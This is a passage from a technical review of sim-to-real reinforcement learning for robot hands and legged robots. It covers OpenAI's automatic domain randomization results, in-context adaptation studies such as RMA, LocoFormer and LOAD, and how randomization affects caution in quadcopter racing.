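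| Policy | Training | ADR entropy | Average in simulation | Average on the robot | Median on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | – | – | 43.4 | 18.8 ± 5.4 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | – | – | 33.8 | 4.0 ± 1.7 | 2 |
| Manual ranges | 13.8 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2 |
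| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | longer, more computing | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | longer, more computing | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42 |

The large ADR policy and the policy trained on manual ranges had the same network, settings and training time, and differed only in the distribution of simulated worlds they trained on. On the robot, the ADR policy reached an average of 13.3 targets and the manual policy 2.7, a difference of almost three standard errors. Five of the ADR policy's ten trials beat the best manual trial, which reached 11. In simulation the manual policy scored slightly higher, but the test worlds there came from the ranges it had trained on.

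The small, medium and large ADR policies are snapshots from a single training run, so the policies with wider ranges also had more training. Comparing them can't show which of the two improved the results. The manual policy had as much training as the large ADR policy and still failed on the robot, which suggests that more training alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, this comparison used only one training run per method, and the variation across a policy's ten trials doesn't show how much a second training run would have differed.

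The new manual policy's score of 2.7 shows how badly a policy can perform when its hand-tuned ranges are out of date. It used the 2018 ranges, which nobody had adjusted to the new setup. Since 2018 the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and improved the simulator. When they ran the 2018 policy again, its average fell from 18.8 to 4.0, presumably because of such changes. Although it was trained with a good deal of randomization, that policy depended on details of one version of the hardware. The same ranges had produced the 18.8 while they still suited the hardware, which is more than the large ADR policy achieved.

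So the matched comparison is good evidence that ADR can replace months of tuning. The evidence that it beats well-tuned ranges is weaker, and comes mainly from the XXL policy's average of 32.0. That policy trained for longer and with more computing power, and its lead over the original average of 18.8 is only about 1.6 standard errors. OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), said performance "eventually doubles over the baseline". The XXL policy's average was 1.7 times the original's, and its median was about 3 times the original's.

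### Results on the cube

In the cube test, each policy had ten attempts to apply the same scramble to a solved cube. Scrambling is about as hard as solving and easier to set up correctly. The full sequence required 43 successful moves, 26 of them rotations, and the team counted 22 moves as half. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one move. Cameras tracked the cube's position and sensors inside it measured the angles of its faces, except in the last row of the table.

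| Policy | ADR entropy | Average moves | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, 2 weeks | at most −0.569 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, 2 weeks | −0.084 | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, XL | 0.467 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, XXL | 0.479 | 26.8 ± 4.9 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ADR, XXL, cameras only | 0.479 | 12.8 ± 3.4 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

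In the matched comparison, between two policies each trained for two weeks, the ADR policy made 3.8 moves and the other made 1.8. Both policies failed, and the small difference between them is much less convincing than the result on the block. The large improvement came only with months of further training.

Akkaya and colleagues conclude that performance on the robot clearly depends on entropy. The XL and XXL policies don't fit that conclusion well, because their entropies are almost identical but their averages are 17.8 and 26.8. Wider ranges therefore don't explain the gap. It could be chance, since it is only about 1.4 standard errors, but it could also come from longer training or some other change made during those months.

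The success rates are also uncertain. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. One of the XXL policy's eight incomplete attempts reached 42 moves, one short of the full scramble.

The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy hadn't been trained under any of these conditions, but it could still carry out several flips and rotations in each. The team didn't count successes in these tests, so we can't tell how much performance suffered. In simulation, they measured whether the policy adapted to changes during an episode, and they attribute much of its success to this adaptation.

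### Does gradual widening matter?

ADR gives the policy wider randomization ranges and widens them gradually. To test whether the gradual widening matters, Akkaya and colleagues took the small, medium, large and XL ranges that ADR had found for the block task and trained a new policy from scratch on each, with the ranges fixed from the start. They trained each new policy for as long as an ordinary ADR run and tested all the policies in simulation on the hand-tuned ranges.

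The ADR policy reached high scores much sooner than any policy with fixed ranges, and training was slower when the fixed ranges were wider. An untrained policy that faces extreme physics from the first episode rarely reaches a target, so it has little reward to learn from. The researchers suspect that with wide enough ranges it would never learn. Their experiment supports widening the ranges gradually to shorten training. They didn't run the fixed-range policies on the robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy trained on wide ranges from the start, given enough time, would control the real hand equally well.

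### What else contributed

One of Akkaya and colleagues' tests suggests that an accurate simulator still matters, although OpenAI wrote in its announcement that ADR "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world". Before the main experiments, they improved the simulated hand by adding tendons that coupled the finger joints, as in the real hand, and by fitting the joints' movements to recordings. On a simplified cube with only two movable faces, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 rotations on the robot, and one trained in the new simulator averaged 14.3, with ten trials each. That gain is roughly similar in size to the gain from ADR on the block.

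The network that interpreted the camera images needed randomization, but ADR helped only slightly more than manual randomization did. Without randomization, the network's estimates of the real cube's orientation were off by 129 degrees on average. Manual randomization reduced the error to 7.8 degrees, and the widest ADR ranges reduced it to 7.5.

### The dispute over the demonstration

The announcement drew criticism within days, mostly about how OpenAI had described the result. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports the objections of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims. Marcus called the work impressive "but mischaracterized". He objected that the network hadn't learned to solve the puzzle, the success rate on hard scrambles was low, the cube contained sensors, and the team hadn't shown that the skill extended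 to other objects. He suggested "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" as a better title.

OpenAI's announcement named the solver, Kociemba's algorithm, and gave both success rates, including the 20%. But its opening sentence said that the company had trained neural networks "to solve the Rubik's Cube", which readers could easily take to mean that the networks had learned to work out the moves. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI community at war* cites a Washington Post headline that said the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its Own – Just Like A Human". It also quotes Zachary Lipton, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who found the research interesting but objected to "weapons-grade press releases" as the main way of publicizing it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called the criticism "bad faith".

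Marcus said that without sensors in the cube, the success rate on a full scramble was zero. Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, replied, "Not true Gary." But the ten camera-only trials that Akkaya and colleagues report support Marcus, since none of them completed the full scramble. Zaremba also said that the results without sensors were weaker because of the vision system. The table supports him on this point, since the same policy averaged 26.8 moves with the sensors and 12.8 without them.

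Two roboticists questioned whether the method would lead to general-purpose robots. In MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, Dmitry Berenson of the University of Michigan said that the block and the cube were isolated tasks, each of which had needed "a huge amount of engineering". Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, who had been amazed by the 2018 result, pointed out that people learning a new kitchen skill don't have to relearn how to move their arms. Marcin Andrychowicz of OpenAI disagreed, arguing that few rigid objects are more complicated than a Rubik's cube and that the same approach would work for other tasks. The experiments support Berenson's description. The physics varied enormously within each task, but the goals were always new orientations of a block, or flips and rotations of a cube. The results are therefore evidence about robustness to hidden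 physics, but provide little evidence about what an agent learns from a wide variety of goals.

### Training robot hands in 2025 and 2026

Randomized simulation is still the usual way to teach a robot hand to turn objects. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of the field, describes reinforcement learning in simulation as the main method for teaching such skills, because human demonstrations of them are hard to provide. ADR is also still used. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) applies it to a different robot hand that turns a cube, and still measures the ranges in nats per dimension. *AnyViewDex* (2026) includes a grasping task in which ADR raises the difficulty through 50 levels.

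Other groups set the ranges by hand, sometimes very narrowly. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), a peg that the hand must insert into a hole weighs between 30 and 40 grams. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) combines fixed ranges for the physics with random pushes that grow stronger on a fixed schedule. Difficulty increases gradually, as in ADR, but doesn't depend on the policy's performance. Language models can also propose the ranges, and Pei mentions that DrEureka's proposals did as well as human-designed ones.

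Recent work relies more on measurement. *Ego2Real* (2026) first fits the simulator to the real hand and then randomizes the mismatch that remains, much as He and Xu recommend. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) calibrates the relation between motor current and torque, and simulates touch. Touch sensors, which OpenAI's team avoided in 2018, are now common inputs. *DexMani* (2026) adds noise to the simulated touch readings and then reduces each one to contact or no contact, which is easier to match between simulator and robot than an exact force.

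Most projects now also split training into two stages. A "teacher" policy learns in simulation using values a real robot couldn't observe, such as the object's mass, and a "student" then learns to imitate the teacher from realistic sensor readings. Pei calls this method nearly universal for hands. HORA, a policy trained only on simulated cylinders, rotated dozens of real objects by inferring their properties from the recent movements of the hand's joints.

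Computing requirements have also shrunk. Simulators that run on graphics processors are 100 to 1,000 times faster than the older kind, and *DexMimicAnything* runs 16,384 simulated worlds on a single processor. Much of the field has moved to recordings of human hands and to large pretrained models, though Pei reports that such models still fail at most tasks that require fine contact. Testing has changed less, and according to Pei, papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals.

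## Does a randomized policy learn about its world while it acts?

Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI built ADR on the hypothesis that a policy with memory, trained in enough different worlds, would learn to adjust to each new one as it acted, rather than become indifferent to physics. A network has a finite number of weights, so with enough worlds it can't memorize a separate solution for each. If no single way of handling the cube works well in all of them either, the policy needs to find out what the current world is like and change its behaviour to suit. The researchers call this *emergent meta-learning* because nobody programmed it or rewarded it directly. The policy only had to learn how the hand and the cube respond to its actions, which is narrower than learning a new task.

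The argument may hold without the assumption of finite capacity. Even a network that could store a perfect solution for every world would have to infer which world it was in before using the right one, because it never sees the physical values. Mikulik and colleagues' networks learned to update on evidence in tasks as small as predicting a biased coin. Limited capacity could still affect whether a policy adapts by recognizing one of many familiar worlds or by using a method that extends to unfamiliar ones, which a real robot needs.

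### Disturbing the simulated hand

To test for this learning, the team ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, up to 50 times, and timed each flip. They ran the same test with rotations. If the policy learns about the cube during a trial, its flips should get faster, slow down when its information goes missing or becomes wrong, and then speed up again. The first flip was the slowest. Later ones settled at about 4 seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the first, and the policy was most likely to fail early in a trial.

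In further runs, the researchers interfered after the 10th flip and again after the 30th, in one of three ways:

- They wiped the policy's memory and left the physics alone. Flip times jumped and then recovered. The jump was much smaller than the slow start of a trial, and hardly any failures followed.
- They redrew all the random physics and left the memory alone. Times jumped and recovered again, but failures were more common than after a wipe, probably because the policy went on acting in ways that suited the old physics.
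- They disabled a random joint of the hand. The policy failed much more often at first, and then less often as the trial went on.

The 1.6 seconds overstates how much the policy learns, because every trial starts with the cube in a random position and after a few flips the hand is holding it more conveniently. The jump after a memory wipe is a better measure, because the cube is already well placed by then. But this measure is also flawed, because the policy receives positions and not speeds, so it needs memory just to tell how fast the cube is moving.

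Redrawing the physics avoids this problem because the policy keeps its memory. The new physics comes from the same ranges as the old, so it should be no harder on average. If the policy handled every world in the same way, we would not expect it to slow down and then recover.

Akkaya and colleagues averaged flip times only over trials that reached all 50 flips, which keeps the set of worlds the same from the first flip to the last. If they had included every trial, the average could have fallen without any learning. Suppose half the worlds are easy, at 3 seconds a flip, and half are hard, at 6 seconds. The first flip then takes 4.5 seconds on average. If the hand drops the cube in every hard world before the 20th flip, the average from then on is 3 seconds, and the policy would seem to have improved even though it had learned nothing. However, the times from completed trials describe only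 worlds in which the policy managed all 50 flips. The failure rates include the other trials too, so some of their decline could come from hard worlds dropping out.

When a joint was disabled partway through, the policy never did quite as well as when a joint was disabled from the start. The researchers suggest that it may have "locked-in" some conclusions, or that it just had ten fewer flips to learn about the damage. The first explanation would make sense for a policy trained in worlds whose physics mostly stays fixed for a whole episode, because old evidence there is nearly always still valid. Even when the joint was disabled from the start, the policy never matched its performance with an undamaged hand, though it kept improving over all 50 flips.

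All these measurements come from simulation. On the real hand, the team had the impression that the policy dropped the cube more often early in a trial and after getting stuck on a difficult rotation. After getting stuck, its memory would have covered several seconds of a nearly motionless cube, which provide little information about how the cube moves in a flip. The team didn't count the drops, so this evidence is only suggestive.

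### What the memory contains

The team also tested whether the network's memory held information about the physics. They recorded the LSTM's memory units in many simulated worlds and trained a small separate network, a *probe*, to guess from these recordings whether a given physical value was above or below average. In new worlds, the probe did little better than chance at the start of an episode. Within seconds, it was right about the size of the Rubik's cube more than 80% of the time, but about the cube's mass only 50–60% of the time, although the heaviest cubes weighed over four times as much as the lightest.

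A second probe estimated the cube's size more finely by dividing the range into eight equal bins. Guessing at random among eight bins leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. In under 5 seconds, about as long as the first flip takes, the policy's memory supplied 0.9 bits, which is like narrowing the eight bins to a little over four. The uncertainty then levelled off at about 2 bits, so the memory held a useful but rough estimate of the cube's size.

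Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only what its task requires. A larger cube makes the faces harder to rotate, while a heavier one makes less difference. The policy for the earlier block task retained more information about mass, and it turned the block by tossing it, so it had to avoid using too much force. This explanation is plausible, but tossing an object also reveals more about its mass than turning it slowly does, so the cube policy may have lacked evidence about mass as well as a use for it. A more powerful probe might also have recovered more information from either policy.

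They also compared four policies for the block task, trained with increasingly wide randomization. After 4.8 seconds, the probe's accuracy on block size was 0.68 for the policy trained with the narrowest randomization, and 0.75, 0.79 and 0.83 for the successively wider ones. This fits the hypothesis that variety makes a policy store more about its world, but the policies with wider ranges also trained for longer, as in the tests on the real hand.

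Mikulik and colleagues found that a good deal can be decoded even from an untrained network, so a probe's success needs to be compared with its results on networks that had no reason to store the information. Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, using Cassie, a two-legged robot. They trained LSTM policies with and without randomization of 61 physical values, then tried to decode those values from both. Randomization made no difference to the decoding of most values. Any recurrent network that recorded the robot's movements also held information about joint damping and mass in its memory.

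The exception was the forward-backward position of the pelvis's centre of mass, which the team had randomized most aggressively. The average decoding error was 1.77 mm for policies trained with randomization and 2.99 mm for the others. Siekmann and colleagues think that one robust gait was good enough for the whole range of masses and damping, but that no single gait could cope with every position of the centre of mass. If so, a randomized policy can settle on a compromise for one parameter and adapt to another, and knowing that a designer randomized a parameter is little help in predicting which it will do.

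Their hardware tests also show that the policies needed both memory and randomization. All ten LSTM policies trained with randomization walked on the real Cassie for at least 40 seconds. Ten LSTM policies trained without it averaged 11.7 seconds, no better than the 12.3 seconds for memoryless policies trained the same way, even though the LSTMs had scored much higher in simulation. Memory had apparently made it easier for the policies to exploit details of the simulator. The memoryless policies trained with randomization shook so badly that the team didn't risk a full test.

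*RAPTOR* (2025) reports similar evidence from a policy that learned to fly 1,000 different simulated quadrotors. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activity in the policy's memory, recovers each quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio. The estimate quickly reaches the right range and keeps improving during the flight.

### Noticing and finding out

The hand gets information about the cube while doing its task, without a separate test. Flipping the cube reveals roughly how big it is, whether or not gaining that information influenced the choice of movement. The gripper in the earlier example had to give up a lift to run its test.

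Akkaya and colleagues therefore found evidence of implicit adaptation, but not of experimentation in the strict sense. One could test for experimentation by giving the policy the cube's size and mass and seeing whether it stopped making some movement that lowered its immediate reward. None of the tests on the hand made that comparison.

Robot designers often have good reason to avoid experiments. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a walking robot on unfamiliar ground has a fraction of a second to adapt, and that a few exploratory steps could end in a damaging fall. Traditional system identification does use "designed excitation", movements chosen for what they reveal, but it does so before the robot starts work. A robot that relies on its ordinary movements can learn only what they happen to show, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists a "sufficiently informative" history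 among the requirements. A robot that senses only its own joints and motion can infer friction, for example, but it cannot infer its absolute position however it moves.

Robots can be trained to experiment. In *Learning What Matters* (2026), robots lift objects to find their mass and scrub them against a surface to find their friction. The training objective explicitly rewards information about the physics. A comparison method that didn't direct its probing at the physics often made the robot wobble, which was less informative. Domain randomization adds no such bonus, so an experiment is worthwhile only if it leads to enough extra reward later.

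### Telling the policy what to estimate

OpenAI let the network learn what to remember. Roboticists call this *implicit* identification, as opposed to *explicit* identification, in which a separate estimator outputs named quantities such as mass or friction. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) draws the distinction in these terms. Peng and colleagues' pushing robot was an early implicit system.

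Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), which Kumar and colleagues developed for a four-legged robot, lies between the two. Training has two stages. In the first, the simulator gives the policy 17 true values, covering the load and its position, the strength of each motor, friction, and the height of the ground. An encoder network E compresses this list, μ, into eight numbers called the *extrinsics*, z, and the encoder and the policy learn together by reinforcement learning. With xₜ for the robot's current state and aₜ for its action,

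$$z = E(\mu), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t,\, a_{t-1},\, z)$$

A real robot has no access to μ, so in the second stage another network learns to estimate z from the states and actions of the last half second. It can do this because a joint never moves exactly as commanded, and the discrepancy depends on the load, the motors and the ground. During this stage the robot walks using the network's estimates, which are poor at first, so the network also learns from histories of the robot stumbling.

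Kumar and colleagues compared the result with several alternatives in simulation. The physical values varied over slightly wider ranges than in training and changed about once a second on average.

| Policy | Information about the physics | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, trained with randomization | none | 62.4% |
| Explicit identification | estimates of the 17 values | 56.5% |
| RMA | estimates of the 8 extrinsics | 73.5% |
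| Expert | true extrinsics | 76.2% |

RMA recovered most of the advantage of knowing the true extrinsics. Estimating all the physical values worked worse than estimating nothing. Kumar and colleagues argue that estimating these values is harder than estimating the extrinsics, and unnecessary. Different combinations of values can produce the same movements (a heavier load and weaker motors might look alike), and the estimator then has to choose between them even if the right response is the same. The extrinsics only need to distinguish worlds that call for different behaviour. The team also tried feeding the history directly to a single policy, as OpenAI had done with its LSTM, but the gaits were unnatural and performance was poor.

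In one crossing, the real robot walked over an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet. When its feet began to slip, its gait was disrupted and two components of the estimated extrinsics changed. The gait then recovered its rhythm with slightly higher torques, while the two components correctly stayed at their new values because the floor was still slippery. The robot succeeded in 90% of its runs across the sheet. Unlike OpenAI's hand, RMA had trained in worlds whose physics changed during an episode, and its estimator uses only the last half second, so old evidence soon stops affecting its estimate.

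An estimate based on a short history can also be wrong, and the first-stage policy learned to act as if certain because it only ever received correct values. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds a third stage that trains the policy again with the imperfect estimates. This lets the policy hedge against errors in them, as a Bayes-optimal policy would from the start, and performance on Cassie improved.

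RMA and explicit identification both need the true physical values during training, so they can only learn about things that the simulator represents. *Context is Everything* (Evans, Thankaraj and Pinto, 2022) removes this requirement. Its implicit method uses a summary of a few earlier interactions in the same world to predict how an object will move, and it is trained only on the accuracy of that prediction. In four of five simulated tasks, the best version had smaller errors than an explicit method trained on the true values. The explicit method did better on the fifth, which was predicting how a lopsided box would move when pushed. On a real robot that slid unfamiliar objects to a target beyond its reach, the implicit method came within 5 cm in 57.1% of attempts, compared with 42.6% for plain domain randomization. The team couldn't train an explicit method for the real robot because nobody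 had measured the objects' true properties.

### LocoFormer: learning a new body in seconds

RMA's estimator adjusts one known robot to different loads and surfaces. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) varied the robot itself in *LocoFormer*. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots, including bipeds, quadrupeds and wheeled versions of both, none an exact copy of a commercial model. They also heavily randomized masses, motor settings and joint limits. One policy had to control all these robots without a description of the body it was in.

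Half a second of history is too little for this. LocoFormer uses a *transformer*, a type of network that can draw on a stored sequence of past observations, with information reaching back about 18 seconds. Each training episode also contained several trials. When the robot fell, the simulator put it back on its feet but kept the policy's memory, much as in the training of DeepMind's game-playing agent AdA. Training maximized the total return over the whole episode, so the policy could benefit from remembering why it had fallen.

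The team tested it on simulated versions of ten robots that had not appeared in training, using 1,000 randomized environments for each. A score of 1 means the robot covered the whole distance to its goal.

| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON1, a biped without ankles |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Recurrent network (GRU), same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
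| Transformer told the body's geometry, short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

LocoFormer nearly matched the specialists, each of which had trained on the specific robot being tested. The recurrent network's 0.37 shows how much the type of memory matters, since that network trained under the same conditions as LocoFormer. A recurrent network has to compress its whole history into a fixed set of units, while a transformer can access each stored step individually. The fourth policy received the robot's geometry but only the last 64 steps of history, a little over a second, and it also did worse than LocoFormer. A description of the body evidently doesn't substitute for observing how it responds, at least when the masses and motors vary as well.

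Five seconds of practice raised the average only from 0.96 to 0.98, so most adaptation either happened within the first attempt or wasn't needed. TRON1 gained the most, typically falling in its early trials and learning to balance in later ones. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues doubled the randomization ranges and measured how long generated robots stayed upright. Robots of all four body types stayed up longer when the policy had more time to adapt.

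In demonstrations on real robots, the researchers locked one knee of a walking quadruped, which left it with three usable legs. It tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking again within 2 to 3 seconds, although no three-legged robot had appeared in training. With its legs cut off below the knee, the robot stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds, then moved forward by making large swings from the thigh. A wheeled robot started walking when the researchers locked its wheels and went back to rolling when they released them. Another robot, balancing on two legs without ankle motors, fell on its first trial but walked stably on the third, even when pushed. These demonstrations show that LocoFormer can adapt to such changes, but not how reliably, because Liu and colleagues give no success rates.

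The robot with the shortened legs did experiment in the weaker sense of trying things until one worked. It is harder to say whether LocoFormer ever makes a movement in order to gain information. The policy used information from the falls, but a policy aimed only at keeping the robot upright would also let it fall if its estimate of the body was wrong. Training counted the reward from every trial, so a deliberate fall would have had to lead to enough extra reward later to make up for the reward it lost. Nobody checked whether the policy takes more risks early in an episode, when there is the most time left to use the information, than at the end.

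Training LocoFormer to be this general took about 500 times as much computing as training one specialist, but that is very little per robot when spread over 100,000 bodies. The designers also had to write the program that generates the bodies, which the paper lists as a limitation because such a program might be hard to write for other skills.

### Estimates, memory or both in 2026

Work in 2026 has not settled whether a policy should estimate specific physical quantities or rely on its memory. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) object in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* that LocoFormer's approach requires long histories and resource-intensive training. Their system estimates each joint's range and the trunk's mass from 0.4 seconds of movement and passes the estimates to a policy trained with the true values. In simulation, the system did better than a policy that mapped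 the history directly to actions. That policy's description suggests it received the same short history. If so, the comparison doesn't show that the system would beat a policy with a memory as long as LocoFormer's.

They then tested the estimator on a real Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, with ten trials per condition. Carrying a 5 kg load, the robot succeeded in 50% of trials, compared with none when the policy assumed a standard body. With one front leg restricted to 30% of its normal range of movement, it succeeded in 80%, compared with 20% when the policy assumed a standard body. The robot used the stiff leg as a crutch and redistributed the work among the other three. The estimator was trained specifically to recognize these two kinds of change, whereas LocoFormer handles far more.

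Other projects avoid the problem by giving the policy a description of its body. In *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a version that had to infer its body's shape from its movements learned to stay up for whole episodes, but levelled off at a lower reward than one that received the shape as an input. For *OmniAct* (2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues generated a million robot arms and trained a policy to imitate successful demonstrations from about 800,000 of them. At every step, this policy receives the positions and axes of the arm's joints. It succeeded in 63.0% of simulated episodes with unfamiliar arms in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 57.9% for the best alternative, and it used different movements for different arms. This variation doesn't show that OmniAct learns while it acts, because its inputs already describe the arm and leave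 it very little to infer.

Large pretrained robot models have also started to use memory to adapt. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that receives a record of its recent observations and actions and can adjust to a new robot without changing its weights. Always supplying the most recent part of the record in training led the model into a "degenerate shortcut", so the developers varied which part it received. Evidently, a network that receives a history won't necessarily use it to learn about its surroundings.

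*LOAD* (Ren, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of estimates and memory. In it, a Go2 robot learned to cross narrow beams while carrying an unknown load on one side. Each of six policies received no information about the load's effect on the robot's mass and balance, an estimate of it, or the true values, and either had or lacked a separate memory that was free to store anything useful. In simulation, when the robot carried 8 kg across a beam 8 cm wide, the policy with no information and no memory succeeded in 41.7% of trials. An estimate alone raised this to 62.0%, and the true values alone to 78.6%. Memory alone raised it to 91.7%, and memory with an estimate to 95.3%.

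The memory therefore helped more than perfect knowledge of the load would have, so it must have supplied something else. The policies had no direct reading of the robot's forward speed, the friction of its feet or the delay in its motors, but a history of movements can reveal all three. Speed changes from moment to moment, so it isn't a hidden parameter in the sense used here. When memory improves a score, some of the benefit may come from keeping track of the present situation rather than from learning what kind of world the policy is in.

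With 192 trials each, the difference between 91.7% and 95.3% could be chance. The estimate helped more clearly when the policies had to rely on a camera instead of a perfect map of the terrain. With 8 kg on a 10 cm beam, the policy with both memory and the estimate succeeded in about 90% of crossings, compared with 70% for memory alone and 12% for the estimate alone. On the real robot, the combined policy carried one-sided loads of up to 6 kg across a 10 cm beam, while the policy with only memory crossed only without a load.

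Training included loads of up to 8 kg. With heavier loads, the mass estimates became less accurate and performance fell. Ren and colleagues could check whether bad estimates were to blame, because one of their policies always received the true values. Without the separate memory, that policy also got worse at 10 to 12 kg. It had correct information about the load but had not learned to walk with one that heavy.

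## When does randomization make behaviour cautious, and what does the caution cost?

A policy can do badly without being cautious, as Ren and colleagues' overloaded robot did, though roboticists often call policies trained with domain randomization "conservative".

### Four meanings of "conservative"

The usual explanation, given in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), is that a policy trained across widely different physics may favour actions that are safe throughout the range, and so behave conservatively even on the *nominal* robot, whose physics matches the designer's best single guess. In practice, "conservative" refers to at least four things, and each needs its own measurement.

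| Meaning | Measurement that would show it |
|---|---|
| Lower return in the nominal world | Scores of policies trained with and without randomization, both tested in the nominal simulator |
| Slower or gentler movement | Speed, force or torque on the same task |
| Wider safety margins | Distance kept from the nearest failure, such as the gap between a foot and the edge of a step |
| Incomplete learning | Whether the deficit shrinks with more training, and whether it persists when the policy receives the hidden parameters |

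Papers often call a policy conservative without measuring how cautiously it behaves. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) trained simulated quadrotors to balance a pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physics, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10% either way. The randomized policy averaged 398 points in training, compared with 428 for the fixed one, and the paper describes this lower score as learning "more conservatively". On 1,000 test episodes with randomized physics, the randomized policy scored 643 and the fixed one 440.

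The two policies were trained in different environments, so one may have scored lower only because its environment was harder. The 30-point gap is also small compared with the spread within each score, which was more than 130 points. Haridevan and colleagues don't report how either policy scored in the nominal environment after training, or how fast or how far the quadrotors moved. Their test is good evidence that randomization improved robustness, but it doesn't show caution in any of the four senses.

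*CycleRL* (2026) uses "conservative" even more loosely. Its self-driving bicycle kept its balance in 99.90% of tests after training with full randomization and in 99.99% without, which the paper calls a "slight conservative bias". The label doesn't seem to fit, because the randomized policy fell slightly more often but steered much more accurately, with an average heading error of 1.15 degrees instead of 5.16.

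### Speed given up in drone racing

The most direct measurements of slower movement come from *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025). The team raced a 3-inch and a 5-inch quadcopter around a figure-eight track with seven gates. The smaller drone had about half the larger one's thrust-to-weight ratio. For each drone, the team measured the physical parameters and trained four specialist policies, varying every parameter by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30% around its measured value. They also trained one general policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones. None of the policies had memory.

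The table gives averages over three real flights of 12 seconds each. The crash rates come from 1,000 simulated flights per drone.

| Randomization | 3-inch: speed (m/s) | 3-inch: gates | 3-inch: simulated crashes | 5-inch: speed (m/s) | 5-inch: gates | 5-inch: simulated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 6 | 0.6% | 7.3 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 7.1 | 39 | 0.3% | 8.7 | 46 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 6.5 | 35 | 0.0% | 8.1 | 48 | 0.3% |
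| 30% | 6.4 | 37 | 0.0% | 7.0 | 42 | 0.1% |
| General | 6.4 | 31 | 5.4% | 7.8 | 46 | 1.2% |

Without randomization, the policies passed only a few gates on the real drones. Once the policies had enough randomization to fly at all, adding more made the specialists slower. Raising randomization from 10% to 30% reduced their speed by about a tenth on the small drone and a fifth on the large one. In simulation, the specialists' average return was about a quarter lower at 30% than with no randomization, but they crashed less. So these policies were conservative both in earning lower return and in moving more slowly.

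The general policy doesn't fit this pattern. It was trained on the widest ranges, yet it flew faster than the 30% specialist on the 5-inch drone and crashed more often in simulation on both drones. This is possibly because the two schemes randomized different things. The 30% scheme multiplied each parameter by a random factor, so one motor could have nearly twice as much effect on the drone's rotation as another. The general scheme varied the strength of all four motors together, and for a drone as responsive as the 5-inch one it kept the differences between them to about 15%. A drone with uneven motors may require more cautious flying than one whose motors are all similarly strong or weak. Ferede and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results show that wider ranges don't always make a policy more cautious.

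The researchers tested whether more information would help by giving the policy its recent actions, its recent states, or the true physical parameters in the randomized simulator. To their surprise, none of these clearly improved the return. If the policy had been flying slowly because it didn't know the drone's physics, the true values should have let it speed up. The researchers suggest that longer training or better tuning might have changed the result. Some of what looks like caution here may therefore be incomplete learning.

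The drones also kept wide safety margins, but randomization probably wasn't the cause. A mathematically optimal lap for the 5-inch drone takes 1.07 seconds. The fastest learned policies, which were trained without randomization, took 1.6 seconds in simulation, mostly because they stayed away from the edges of the gates. Even an optimal lap takes 1.53 seconds if it passes through the centre of every gate. Ferede and colleagues attribute the margins to the reward.

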